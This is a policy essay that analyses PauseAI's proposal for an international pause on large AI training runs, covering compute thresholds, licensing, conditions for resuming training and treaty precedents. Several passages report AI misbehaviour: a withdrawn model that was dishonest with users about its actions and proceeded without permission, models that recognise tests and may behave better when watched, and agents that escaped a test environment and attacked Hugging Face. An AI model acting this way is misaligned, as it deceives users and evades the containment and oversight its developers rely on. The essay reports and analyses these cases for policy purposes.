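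Tan's last point no longer holds up well, given Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, and the rest is only half right. Models that reason for a long time before answering usually need further training to do so, and that training can be a large run in its own right. PauseAI's compute test would cover it if officials counted every stage. But none of the three tests applies to gains that need no training, such as those from running a thousand copies of a finished model on a problem for a week. PauseAI also supports a pause on "relevant" runtime improvements, but it hasn't set a threshold for them comparable to 10^25 FLOP.

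### Narrow AI without a definition

Both dated versions contain a note that the rule "does not target narrow AI systems, like image recognition used for diagnosing cancer". PauseAI has deliberately left "narrow" undefined, explaining in another version of its objections page that a definition would create "strong incentives to stretch" it. This seems right, since companies would have reason to call their chatbots specialised writing tools.

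The three tests therefore have to separate narrow from general systems by themselves. They do this reasonably well for now, because most specialised models are small. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has about 93 million parameters, roughly one ten-thousandth of the parameter limit. Even the much larger ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale built to design new proteins, is at a tenth of the limits on both parameters and FLOP.

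If a later protein model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute test would cover it, but the note about narrow AI would appear to exempt it. Without a definition of narrow AI, there would be no way to settle which applies. The note is better read as a prediction that specialised models will stay below the compute threshold than as an exemption for models that exceed it.

PauseAI does not want a blanket exemption for narrow models because, it argues, they can pick up general abilities by getting very good at their tasks, as chatbots did by learning to predict the next word. It imagines an image generator so powerful that it can draw pictures of working computer code, and a video generator that can produce a film of an AI planning a successful takeover. These examples are a bit fanciful, but large video models do learn a good deal about how objects and people behave. Protein models raise a separate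 worry, since someone could use one to design something harmful even if the model had no general ability. PauseAI's tests don't address that danger in models below the size limits.

### The billion-parameter licence

PauseAI also proposes a lower threshold, above which training runs would need the agency's approval. It would cover models "above a certain size (e.g. 1 billion parameters)", one-thousandth of the parameter limit in the three tests. Developers of models above that higher limit would also have to guarantee safety. PauseAI presents approval partly as a way to let researchers learn from larger systems when they can show that a particular run is safe.

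A language model with a billion parameters is very small by current standards. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion and struggled to stay on topic for more than a few paragraphs. In 2024 the engineer Andrej Karpathy reproduced it on eight H100s in 24 hours for $672. At the speed calculated above, this took about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/40,000 of the compute limit. Under PauseAI's example he would still have needed the agency's permission, because the model has more than a billion parameters.

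The size threshold would also cover some of the narrow systems that PauseAI promises to exempt. AlphaFold 2 falls below it, but ESM3 is almost a hundred times too big. Virchow2G is also above it, with about 1.9 billion parameters. The medical company Paige and researchers at Microsoft built Virchow2G to analyse microscope images of tumours, and PauseAI's own example of a narrow system is image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The note about narrow AI doesn't exempt these models, because it belongs to the rule on guaranteed safety, and the agency's approval power applies to "AI models" of every kind.

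PauseAI ties approval to the size of the model rather than the size of the training run, so small adjustments to existing models would probably need approval too. For example, a student who spends an evening adapting a free 8-billion-parameter model to medieval Latin would be training a model above the one-billion-parameter threshold. People make adjustments like this many thousands of times a year. The agency would either need a huge staff or have to approve most requests automatically, which would make the licence effectively a register.

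PauseAI may not have meant any of this. The "e.g." marks the number as an illustration, and a government could choose a higher one. Counting FLOP would also work better than counting parameters. MIRI's monitoring begins at 10^22 FLOP, 40 times what Karpathy's run used and a far larger multiple of what the student's used. MIRI combines this with a rule for any cluster of chips equivalent to 16 H100s or more. A cluster of the minimum size would need about three weeks to do 10^22 FLOP.

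### The same number in European law

The European Union's AI Act also has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but exceeding it triggers regulation instead of a pause. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the label, and the Commission can apply it to smaller models that pose such a risk. The Act counts cumulative compute, and its preamble includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, which closes a gap in PauseAI's proposal.

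The European threshold starts a process, so a badly placed threshold means some extra staff time and paperwork for a developer. Under PauseAI's treaty, the same error would stop the project. A prohibition therefore needs a threshold that catches few harmless projects, even though a reporting duty can reasonably catch many. For this reason, experts who favor compute thresholds don't necessarily support PauseAI's use of them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty ideas that cites PauseAI's, also recommends a compute threshold, but as a trigger for oversight. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports a 2024 survey of 166 experts, who generally agreed that different purposes should have different types of threshold.

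A numerical threshold can still be reasonable. In comments on a Californian report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) defended thresholds by comparing them with speed limits. Nothing makes 65 miles per hour special compared with 66, it argued, but governments have to choose a number. LawAI also agreed with the report that officials would need to update the numbers as technology changes. PauseAI's proposal provides for changes to its list of dangerous capabilities but not to the three tests.

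It is unclear whether an update should raise or lower the compute threshold. Officials who want to regulate only the few leading developers will raise it as large training runs become routine. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. Officials who want to regulate systems above a fixed level of danger have to lower it as algorithms improve, which is the reasoning behind MIRI's figure of 10^24. PauseAI's headline, "the most powerful general AI systems", suggests raising the threshold, while its explanation of the capability test suggests lowering it.

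## What would have to be shown before training resumes

PauseAI has worded its condition for resuming training in at least four ways, which would lead to very different treaties. In the proposal's headline, the pause lasts "until we know how to build them safely". The treaty measures would allow training only if a system's safety "can be guaranteed". In its FAQ, PauseAI asks for "provably safe AI". On its page about objections, it asks for a "good enough consensus" that people can develop aligned AI of any power, then asks for proof again a few lines later.

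These wordings differ in scope as well as strictness. Knowing how to build safe AI would end the pause for everyone, whereas a guarantee applies to one system at a time. Suppose a company wants to train a model no more capable than one that millions of people have used since 2024 without disaster. It could argue strongly that this model is safe, even though nobody yet has a method for aligning AI that works at every level of capability. An agency that judged each system separately might let the company go ahead, but one waiting for the consensus would not.

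PauseAI also never says what a system has to be safe from. In the FAQ, it writes that current models are not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably won't be either. If "safe" means only "won't end humanity", PauseAI already thinks most near-term models are likely to be safe, and they are off-limits only because it demands a guarantee.

### Proof

To prove something about a program, engineers write down exactly what the program must never do and then show by logic that no input can make it do that. They have done this for small pieces of critical software. The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, has roughly 9,000 lines of code, and proving that it meets its specification took about 20 person-years.

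A large AI model consists mostly of billions of parameters that nobody chose by hand. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how such agreements could end, describes a 2023 proposal for addressing this by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Researchers would use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to extract the algorithm the network has learned. They would then state the safety requirement in formal language and attach a proof that the extracted program meets it. Any computer could check the proof before running the program.

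Nobody has done this for a large language model, and the requirement may be harder to write than the proof. "Never send this password over the network" is easy to state formally, but "never manipulate a voter" isn't, because it depends on facts about people that no specification contains.

A weaker proof would only put an upper limit on the probability of harm, and that limit would have to be extremely low. A proof that the chance of a disastrous action is at most one in a billion per task would still allow an average of one disaster a day if customers gave the model a billion tasks a day.

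Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable. A less demanding condition, based on current interpretability research, would require developers to produce a capable model whose outputs researchers can explain through a complete list of "features", the concepts the network computes with. But researchers haven't agreed on a precise test for when such a list is complete.

### Safety cases

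*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. An engineer splits one large claim, such as "this training run will not cause serious harm", into smaller ones: the model can't reach the internet, monitors would notice if it tried, and smaller versions behaved well. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge each one separately.

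"Acceptably safe" is a much lower standard than a guarantee. PauseAI's FAQ compares AI development to boarding a plane that its engineers give a 14% chance of crashing. Few people would board that plane, but millions fly every day without proof that their planes can't crash. Regulators approve those planes because evidence shows that the risk is very low. The analogy therefore supports a demand for safety cases better than a demand for proof.

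Much of the evidence that an AI model is safe comes from tests, which have limits. If a model gets through n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean trials, and the trials have to resemble real use. Finke describes an experiment in which well-rewarded testers spent 3,000 hours looking for a way to make a system produce harmful output on all ten of its test cases. None succeeded. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

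*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI safety, with contributions from over 100 experts. It is part of a series that governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit. According to One Giant Leap's summary, *The AI evidence dilemma*, developers can't guarantee that harmful behaviours won't appear in future systems, and tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in the real world. Another summary, Fattahi's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), adds that models are learning to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, three million clean trials could be very weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

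Developers have moved towards safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

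The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with set levels that block further progress, and store records of its actions where nobody can alter them. A monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues find significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have produced so far.

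OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage and recommends training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI writes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on containment during research. These measures might be enough for a safety case about the training run, but they give little evidence of how the model would behave outside the laboratory, which is PauseAI's main concern.

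### Expert agreement

One of the four conditions, a "good enough consensus", would be harder to meet than it sounds because experts disagree widely. PauseAI's FAQ cites AI safety researchers' estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from superintelligence, which range from 2% to 97% and average 30%. AI researchers in general gave a median of 5%. A panel of safety researchers would probably keep the pause in place much longer than a panel of ordinary AI researchers, so whoever chose the panel would largely decide the result.

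The panel would also need a question to answer. Finke considers asking it how likely a catastrophe would be over, say, the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments might reject the answer if they weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the experts or are willing to take more risk. Alternatively, the panel could publish a list of technical problems and judge proposed solutions, as mathematicians do for the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven famous problems in mathematics. Solutions would be easier to judge than the likelihood of a catastrophe, but the list might omit the problem that turns out to matter.

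### GPT-6.1 Astra as a test

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the reasons. The model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it in later releases.

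GPT-6.1 Astra would fail under all four wordings. OpenAI has no proof that it is safe, the test results undermine any safety case for releasing it, and the company's researchers raised the concerns. A retrained version that behaves as well as GPT-6 Astra would be harder to judge. OpenAI might well release it, since it would be no worse than a product already in use. But OpenAI would still have no proof or guarantee that it is safe, and experts would be no closer to agreeing on how to align AI of any power. At best, OpenAI might have an acceptable safety case for some limited uses.

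OpenAI found the deception by testing a model it had already trained, but PauseAI wants assurance before training starts, when the new model cannot yet be tested. Tests on the base model might not have helped, because the fault may have come from the later training. The oversight that the proposal requires during training could catch an unsafe model early, but it could not guarantee beforehand that the model would be safe.

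### Who decides

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. PauseAI would give the power of approval to the international agency, but it hasn't said what evidence the agency should accept.

The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty would allow training by default and start a pause when AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, decide that the risks have become unacceptable. Training would continue if the institutes couldn't tell, whereas PauseAI's rule would keep it illegal for as long as there is doubt. Because the evidence is so thin, this difference could matter more than the choice between proof and consensus.

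Whoever judges whether the conditions have been met would be under pressure. Finke expects companies to put great effort into satisfying the letter of any condition, regardless of its purpose, and others might try to keep the restrictions after AI had become safe. Precedent offers little help, because none of the eight cases of international agreements Finke surveyed specified conditions for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. The cases included the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Paris climate agreement.

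Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute. A new organisation would spend that time working out the conditions for relaxing it. If governments still couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let the agreement end. This avoids having to define safety now, but a government that wanted to race could reject every condition and wait for the agreement to end. PauseAI's default has the opposite weakness, since a country that was behind in AI could keep its rivals paused by never being satisfied.

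### Why safety isn't enough

Suppose a company solved alignment completely, so that its model never lied, never exceeded its instructions and did exactly what the chief executive wanted. The model would meet the safety condition, but the chief executive might become the most powerful person alive. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse an order. An AI that could do all of their work would remove that check, and good alignment would make it more useful to a would-be dictator.

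PauseAI therefore has a second condition, that even safe, controllable AI be under "strong democratic control." A national project that answered to an elected parliament would be democratic in the ordinary sense, but it would still leave one country in charge, which PauseAI also rules out. The treaty would also have to include China, whose government doesn't face competitive elections. So "democratic" must describe decisions between countries at least as much as decisions within them.

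A single international AI project is one possible answer. Finke thinks it could make AI development more democratic, but that few governments would want to create it because it might become much more powerful than any one member state. PauseAI says it isn't proposing centralised development, which it thinks would create a single point of failure. Its 2026 idea of letting coalitions of countries block a release is the closest it has come to proposing a mechanism.

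OpenAI has proposed two similar conditions for fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company said that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". PauseAI would apply its conditions much more widely, to all of the most powerful general systems.

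The second condition could keep the pause going by itself. PauseAI says what should happen if alignment proves unsolvable, but not what should happen if researchers solve it and governments never agree on who controls the result. Read literally, the proposal would continue the pause in that case.

### Is the pause temporary?

The proposal would keep training illegal forever if alignment proves unsolvable, but this rule changes little in practice. Training stays illegal without a solution anyway, and it would be very hard to show that none exists. A government enforcing the treaty in 2060 wouldn't need to know whether alignment was impossible or merely very difficult.

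The pause is temporary in the same sense as the ban on selling a new drug, which lifts once trials show that the drug is safe and, for some drugs, never lifts. Da Rui and Fournes write that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless" it knows how to keep them safe and under control. As an unusual fallback if alignment research stalls, PauseAI suggests that people could try to augment their own intelligence with other technologies.

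Whether training can resume also depends on how the treaty is drafted. Finke explains that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can end under its own provisions or with the consent of all parties. If the pause treaty had no provision for ending, one country could keep it in force forever by withholding consent. PauseAI doesn't want any single country to be able to veto the treaty's creation, and it would need a similar rule for ending the treaty.

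### The case against an indefinite pause

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher at EleutherAI, made a related case against pausing at all. Barnett's argument starts from the difficulty of strictly proving that a new AI system is safe. He sees no way to do it, because the main fear is that the system will hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubts that companies could provide such proof within decades without an incredible breakthrough in interpretability.

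He also expects politics to extend a pause. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months and became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett contrasts this with the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which scientists lifted quickly. His example of the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests doesn't fit as neatly as he suggests. It led to a treaty in 1963, but the moratorium itself collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Long pauses can fail by lasting too long or by ending too soon. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, had unlimited duration but ended after the United States withdrew in 2002. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

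During a long delay, people would also go without the wealth and medical advances that AI might bring, and a cure that arrives 30 years late would not help those who die in the meantime. PauseAI's objections page mentions a related worry of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that AI could become taboo altogether. Humanity might then face other existential risks that AI could have helped it avoid.

The most serious claim is that enforcing a long pause could lead to tyranny. Barnett thinks training a human-level AI may eventually take only about 10^24 FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, and he cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed in computer vision every nine months. If both trends continued for ten years, the cost would fall to about $6. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers and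 suppress ideas, which he thinks only a global police state could keep doing for more than a few decades. The habits and institutions of such a state might outlast the pause. Belrose also fears that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

The $6 figure is an extreme extrapolation, since a pause would slow the research that makes training cheaper, but training would still get cheaper. Barnett's fear of a police state depends on a pause that lasts for decades, which depends on a standard as strict as proof. A ten-year pause that ended with good safety cases would need much less surveillance. One commenter on his essay replied that states would almost certainly give up on a pause before they accepted totalitarianism, but PauseAI would then lose the pause it wants. Barnett concedes that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent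 AI catastrophe. He doesn't think the evidence for a catastrophe is strong enough, and this explains much of his disagreement with PauseAI.

PauseAI responds to the worry that a pause would never end by stating the conditions for resuming. This would help more if PauseAI had settled on one condition. The one it chooses in that response, "provably safe", is the most vulnerable to Barnett's argument. Belrose also expects the decision to lift a pause to become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research, and a vague condition would make that more likely.

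The reply about scope is stronger. PauseAI wants to stop only the largest general models and expects most future AI to remain legal. Protein models and medical image analysis could therefore continue, and some of the losses would be smaller than Barnett fears. But the proposal's fixed thresholds cover more ordinary models as the technology improves, so the reply gets weaker the longer the pause lasts. PauseAI's remaining answer is that the agency could approve particular training runs without ending the pause.

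### Does safety research need larger models?

Belrose's main objection is that a pause would damage the research it is meant to help. Researchers learn by testing a method, seeing it fail and correcting it. She argued in 2023 that a pause would limit them to testing on models no stronger than GPT-4, which they could already align pretty well. She cited the years before 2020 as a natural experiment, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose systems to study, worked largely on theory, and in her view achieved very little.

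Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on the pause debate describes a compromise that follows from the same premise. If research goes better with more advanced AI, the best time to pause is just before AI becomes dangerous. Alexander acknowledges that nobody may know when that is. PauseAI prefers to act early, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to plan for the shortest deadline when the deadline is uncertain. It adds that an early pause can still work if enforcement is imperfect.

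Recent evidence supports Belrose's premise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. Researchers studying only weaker models might not have found these problems. But Belrose's objection is weaker than it was in 2023, because a pause starting now would leave researchers with much better models than GPT-4, including some that deceive users and exceed their instructions, so there would be plenty to study for years.

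The objection still applies to experiments that involve training. For example, a researcher might train a model to deceive and then check whether the usual tests catch it. Read literally, PauseAI's compute limit would rule out even a small experiment of this kind on a frontier model.

PauseAI would let the agency approve particular training runs if "we can assure their safety". This condition is close to circular, because researchers want bigger systems partly to learn how to assure safety. It is also unclear whether approval would replace the guarantee that models above the thresholds need.

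The exception makes more sense if the agency asks whether an experiment is safe, and leaves the safety of releasing the model for later. A biologist can study a dangerous virus in a secure laboratory without showing that the virus is harmless. Similarly, the agency could approve a run somewhat larger than the last one, in a sealed data centre, and require the results before considering the next. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, holding back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment.

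This approach depends on the laboratory being secure, which was not a safe assumption in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone for highly capable models, and it now has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of its research systems. An agency that approved larger training runs would have to do similar tests before each one, and a failed test would be a good reason to refuse.

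## The treaty and the international agency

An agency that decides whether a company may train a model needs legal authority in the country where the company works, and PauseAI wants a treaty to provide it. Its main argument is that a country that slows down loses money and influence, whereas everyone shares the danger if it carries on. In an undated copy of its objections page, PauseAI calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared field because each gains by adding another cow. In a copy from December 2025, it calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

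Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much harm governments expect. Suppose two countries lead in AI. A country that races alone gains 10 units, and if both race, each gains 5. Whether one country races or both do, each country suffers the same expected harm, because a disaster wouldn't stop at the border. The table shows how one country fares when that harm is 6 and when it is 12.

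| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 6, country pauses | 0 | −6 |
| Harm of 6, country races | 4 | −1 |
| Harm of 12, country pauses | 0 | −12 |
| Harm of 12, country races | −2 | −7 |

With a harm of 6, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both countries end up at −1 if they race and at 0 if they pause. A promise to pause won't hold unless a country that breaks it loses more than the 4 it gains. With a harm of 12, a country does best by doing the same as its rival, so each mainly needs to see that the other has stopped.

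PauseAI thinks the harm could be enormous, so by its own estimates a pause would be fairly stable once it began. But governments mostly behave as though the harm were small. Unless campaigners can change leaders' minds about the risk, the treaty will need heavy penalties to hold it together.

The main alternative to a treaty is for one country to win the AI race and use its lead to make AI safe. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI objects that racing ahead of China would give American companies only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. A treaty could allow years for this work, but a country can pursue a lead without other countries' agreement.

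### Lasers and refrigerants

The two bans that PauseAI cites as precedents, on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, worked quite differently.

In October 1995, countries agreed not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently or transfer them to anyone, and the ban took effect in 1998. It doesn't cover developing or building the weapons, it has no inspectors, and it exempts blindness that other military lasers cause as a side effect. Armies gave up very little, since they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and few generals thought that blinding soldiers would win a war. A treaty on this model would forbid using a superintelligence but allow training one, and PauseAI considers it far too late to intervene after training.

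The ban on CFCs is a much better precedent. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with 24 countries and the European Community and eventually included every member of the UN. It could take effect once 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no small country could block it alone. At first it required only a cut of about half by the end of the century. Within a few years, as the science became clearer and substitutes appeared, countries strengthened this to a full phase-out.

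Staying out of the Montreal Protocol was expensive and joining was fairly cheap, for three reasons. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with the cost. CFC manufacturers, led by the American company DuPont, could sell replacements to the same customers.

A pause on AI could copy the trade rule, because chips come from a few suppliers who could refuse to sell to countries outside the treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes such a rule, allowing only members to own or run the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence. PauseAI's proposal has no equivalent of the fund. A country with no AI industry would give up its chance to build one and get nothing in return except safety, which it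 would also get if it stayed out and everyone else paused.

It is harder to find an equivalent of the substitutes. The nearest is narrow AI, which PauseAI wants to leave alone. A hospital can use narrow software to find tumours without needing a general model, but such software can't give a government the strategic advantage of general AI.

American officials estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would be worth it for the United States even if no other country did the same, because the cuts would cost less than the skin cancer they prevented. The United States, the leading producer, therefore had good reason to act alone. PauseAI says the leader in AI does not.

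Cheating on the CFC ban also leaves a trace in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that levels of one CFC were falling more slowly than expected, and a year later they traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. Emissions dropped again after the Chinese authorities acted. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, so inspectors have to look for the chips and the electricity.

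The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 resembles PauseAI's plan more closely than either of its own examples, since it limits a technology that brings great power. According to the annotated draft, people generally credit that treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, although India, Pakistan and Israel got the bomb without joining it and North Korea did so after leaving it. Four failures in half a century is a good record for nuclear weapons, but the same record would be terrible for superintelligence if a single uncontrolled system could be a catastrophe.

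### A treaty that no country can veto

In October 2024 PauseAI still wanted every UN member to sign the treaty, but by February 2025 it wanted a fast process that included the United States and China and was "impervious to vetoes by any single country".

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't bind a country without its consent, which limits what the newer demand can mean. If 150 countries agree to stop training large models and Brazil doesn't, they can go ahead without Brazil, but Brazil may lawfully keep training. A refusal hardly matters if the country trains no frontier models, but one from the United States or China would be decisive, so calling their involvement "crucial" gives each of them a veto in practice.

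Earlier treaties show how hard it is to move quickly, include the great powers and avoid vetoes all at once. Campaigners and friendly governments produced a ban on anti-personnel landmines in about 14 months, between October 1996 and December 1997, by going ahead without the United States, Russia and China, which have never joined. Five European countries near Russia gave notice in 2025 that they would leave, because they no longer felt safe without landmines while Russia had them.

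The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, by contrast, has still not taken effect. India blocked the text at the disarmament conference in Geneva, where every country had a veto, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But 44 named countries must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Thirty years later, nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, most nuclear powers stopped testing, which suggests that a treaty can influence countries before it binds them. Relying on this for AI would be risky, because a nuclear test is easy to detect and a government gains little from one more test.

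PauseAI's demand is better read as a call for countries to consent once, when they join, to let a majority make certain decisions later. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on the list, and the decision binds members that voted against it. Adding a new chemical still requires each country's agreement. An AI treaty could let members lower a compute threshold by a similar vote but require a new round of ratification for any new kind of restriction. In practice, members of the Montreal Protocol have preferred consensus, and the United States and China may not want to be outvoted on an industry this important to them.

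The Security Council can also bind countries that object, because they accepted its authority when they joined the UN. In 2004 it ordered every country to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. A similar order on AI training would be faster than a treaty, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it.

In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI expects a small group of countries to start the treaty and others to join, which is more realistic than either version of the proposal here. In *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, the Toda Peace Institute criticises starting with a closed group of democratic states, an idea it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It argues that a system that leaves out large parts of the world will struggle to achieve verification and legitimacy. The point about legitimacy seems right. Verification depends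 less on how many countries join, because a few hold most of the advanced chips, but a group of democracies would leave out China, where inspectors would be needed most.

Rivals need to fear something more than each other before they will join the same group. MIRI's *The Coalition* lists former enemies who became allies, such as Britain and France in the Crimean War, 39 years after Napoleon's defeat, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. These examples show that rivalry doesn't always prevent an alliance, but the Chinese parties were facing an invading army, while the danger from AI is still a prediction that many officials doubt.

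### The summits after Seoul

PauseAI's complaint in 2025 that international AI summits had produced nothing legally binding still holds. The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits ended with declarations and company promises. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit, and more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, whose commitments are all voluntary.

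The number of countries signing has roughly tripled since Bletchley Park, while the subject has moved from loss of control to economic benefits and access. In 2024, PauseAI wanted a text that every UN member would sign, which is probably easiest to get if the text imposes no obligations.

The early summits produced the network of AI safety institutes and the expert panel that reports on the evidence, but neither can stop a training run.

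### Washington and Beijing

The talks between the United States and China matter more for PauseAI's proposal, since a pause needs both countries. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States and China resumed contacts on AI under Donald Trump. On 24 September 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held an AI dialogue, which Fortune called their first. The same day, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump, discussing his summit with Xi, said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

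The summit nevertheless produced an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. PauseAI uses the term for machines far beyond human ability, so readers who know its vocabulary could easily misunderstand what the dialogue covers.

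According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims on 10 November, saying he expected the countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

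Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Back in Washington, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" and said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

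In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. PauseAI's treaty would require both governments to abandon this competitive reasoning. The two presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

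None of these agreements limits training, but they resemble the early steps of a plan MIRI has sketched. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each tracked its own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, share information about their most capable systems and warn each other of major training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and run joint trials of ways to verify them. By late November 2026 the countries had agreed on a channel for incidents and planned to share testing methods, but they had not announced a promise about cyberattacks or advance notice of training runs. The next useful test of the talks is whether either country agrees to give that notice.

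The London think tank Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its AI industry through international agreements when it could regulate at home, and that China can't accept verification. Durable rules may therefore come only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months before the September summit, which produced a hotline, so a crisis would presumably have to be worse to lead to a pause.

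### What the agency would do

The agency PauseAI proposes could refuse to allow large training runs and model releases, and it would presumably carry out the treaty's inspections too.

The IAEA has much less power than the agency PauseAI proposes. It is best known for checking that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. A country reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, check seals and cameras, and compare the results with the reports. If they find a serious discrepancy, the IAEA's board of 35 countries can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

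Under PauseAI's plan, the international agency could forbid a company in California to train a model, even if the American government approved of it. The IAEA has no such power over nuclear reactors. National regulators license them, and the IAEA's safety standards are mostly advice that countries may write into their own laws. If France wanted to build a reactor that the IAEA's experts thought unsafe, they could object but not forbid it.

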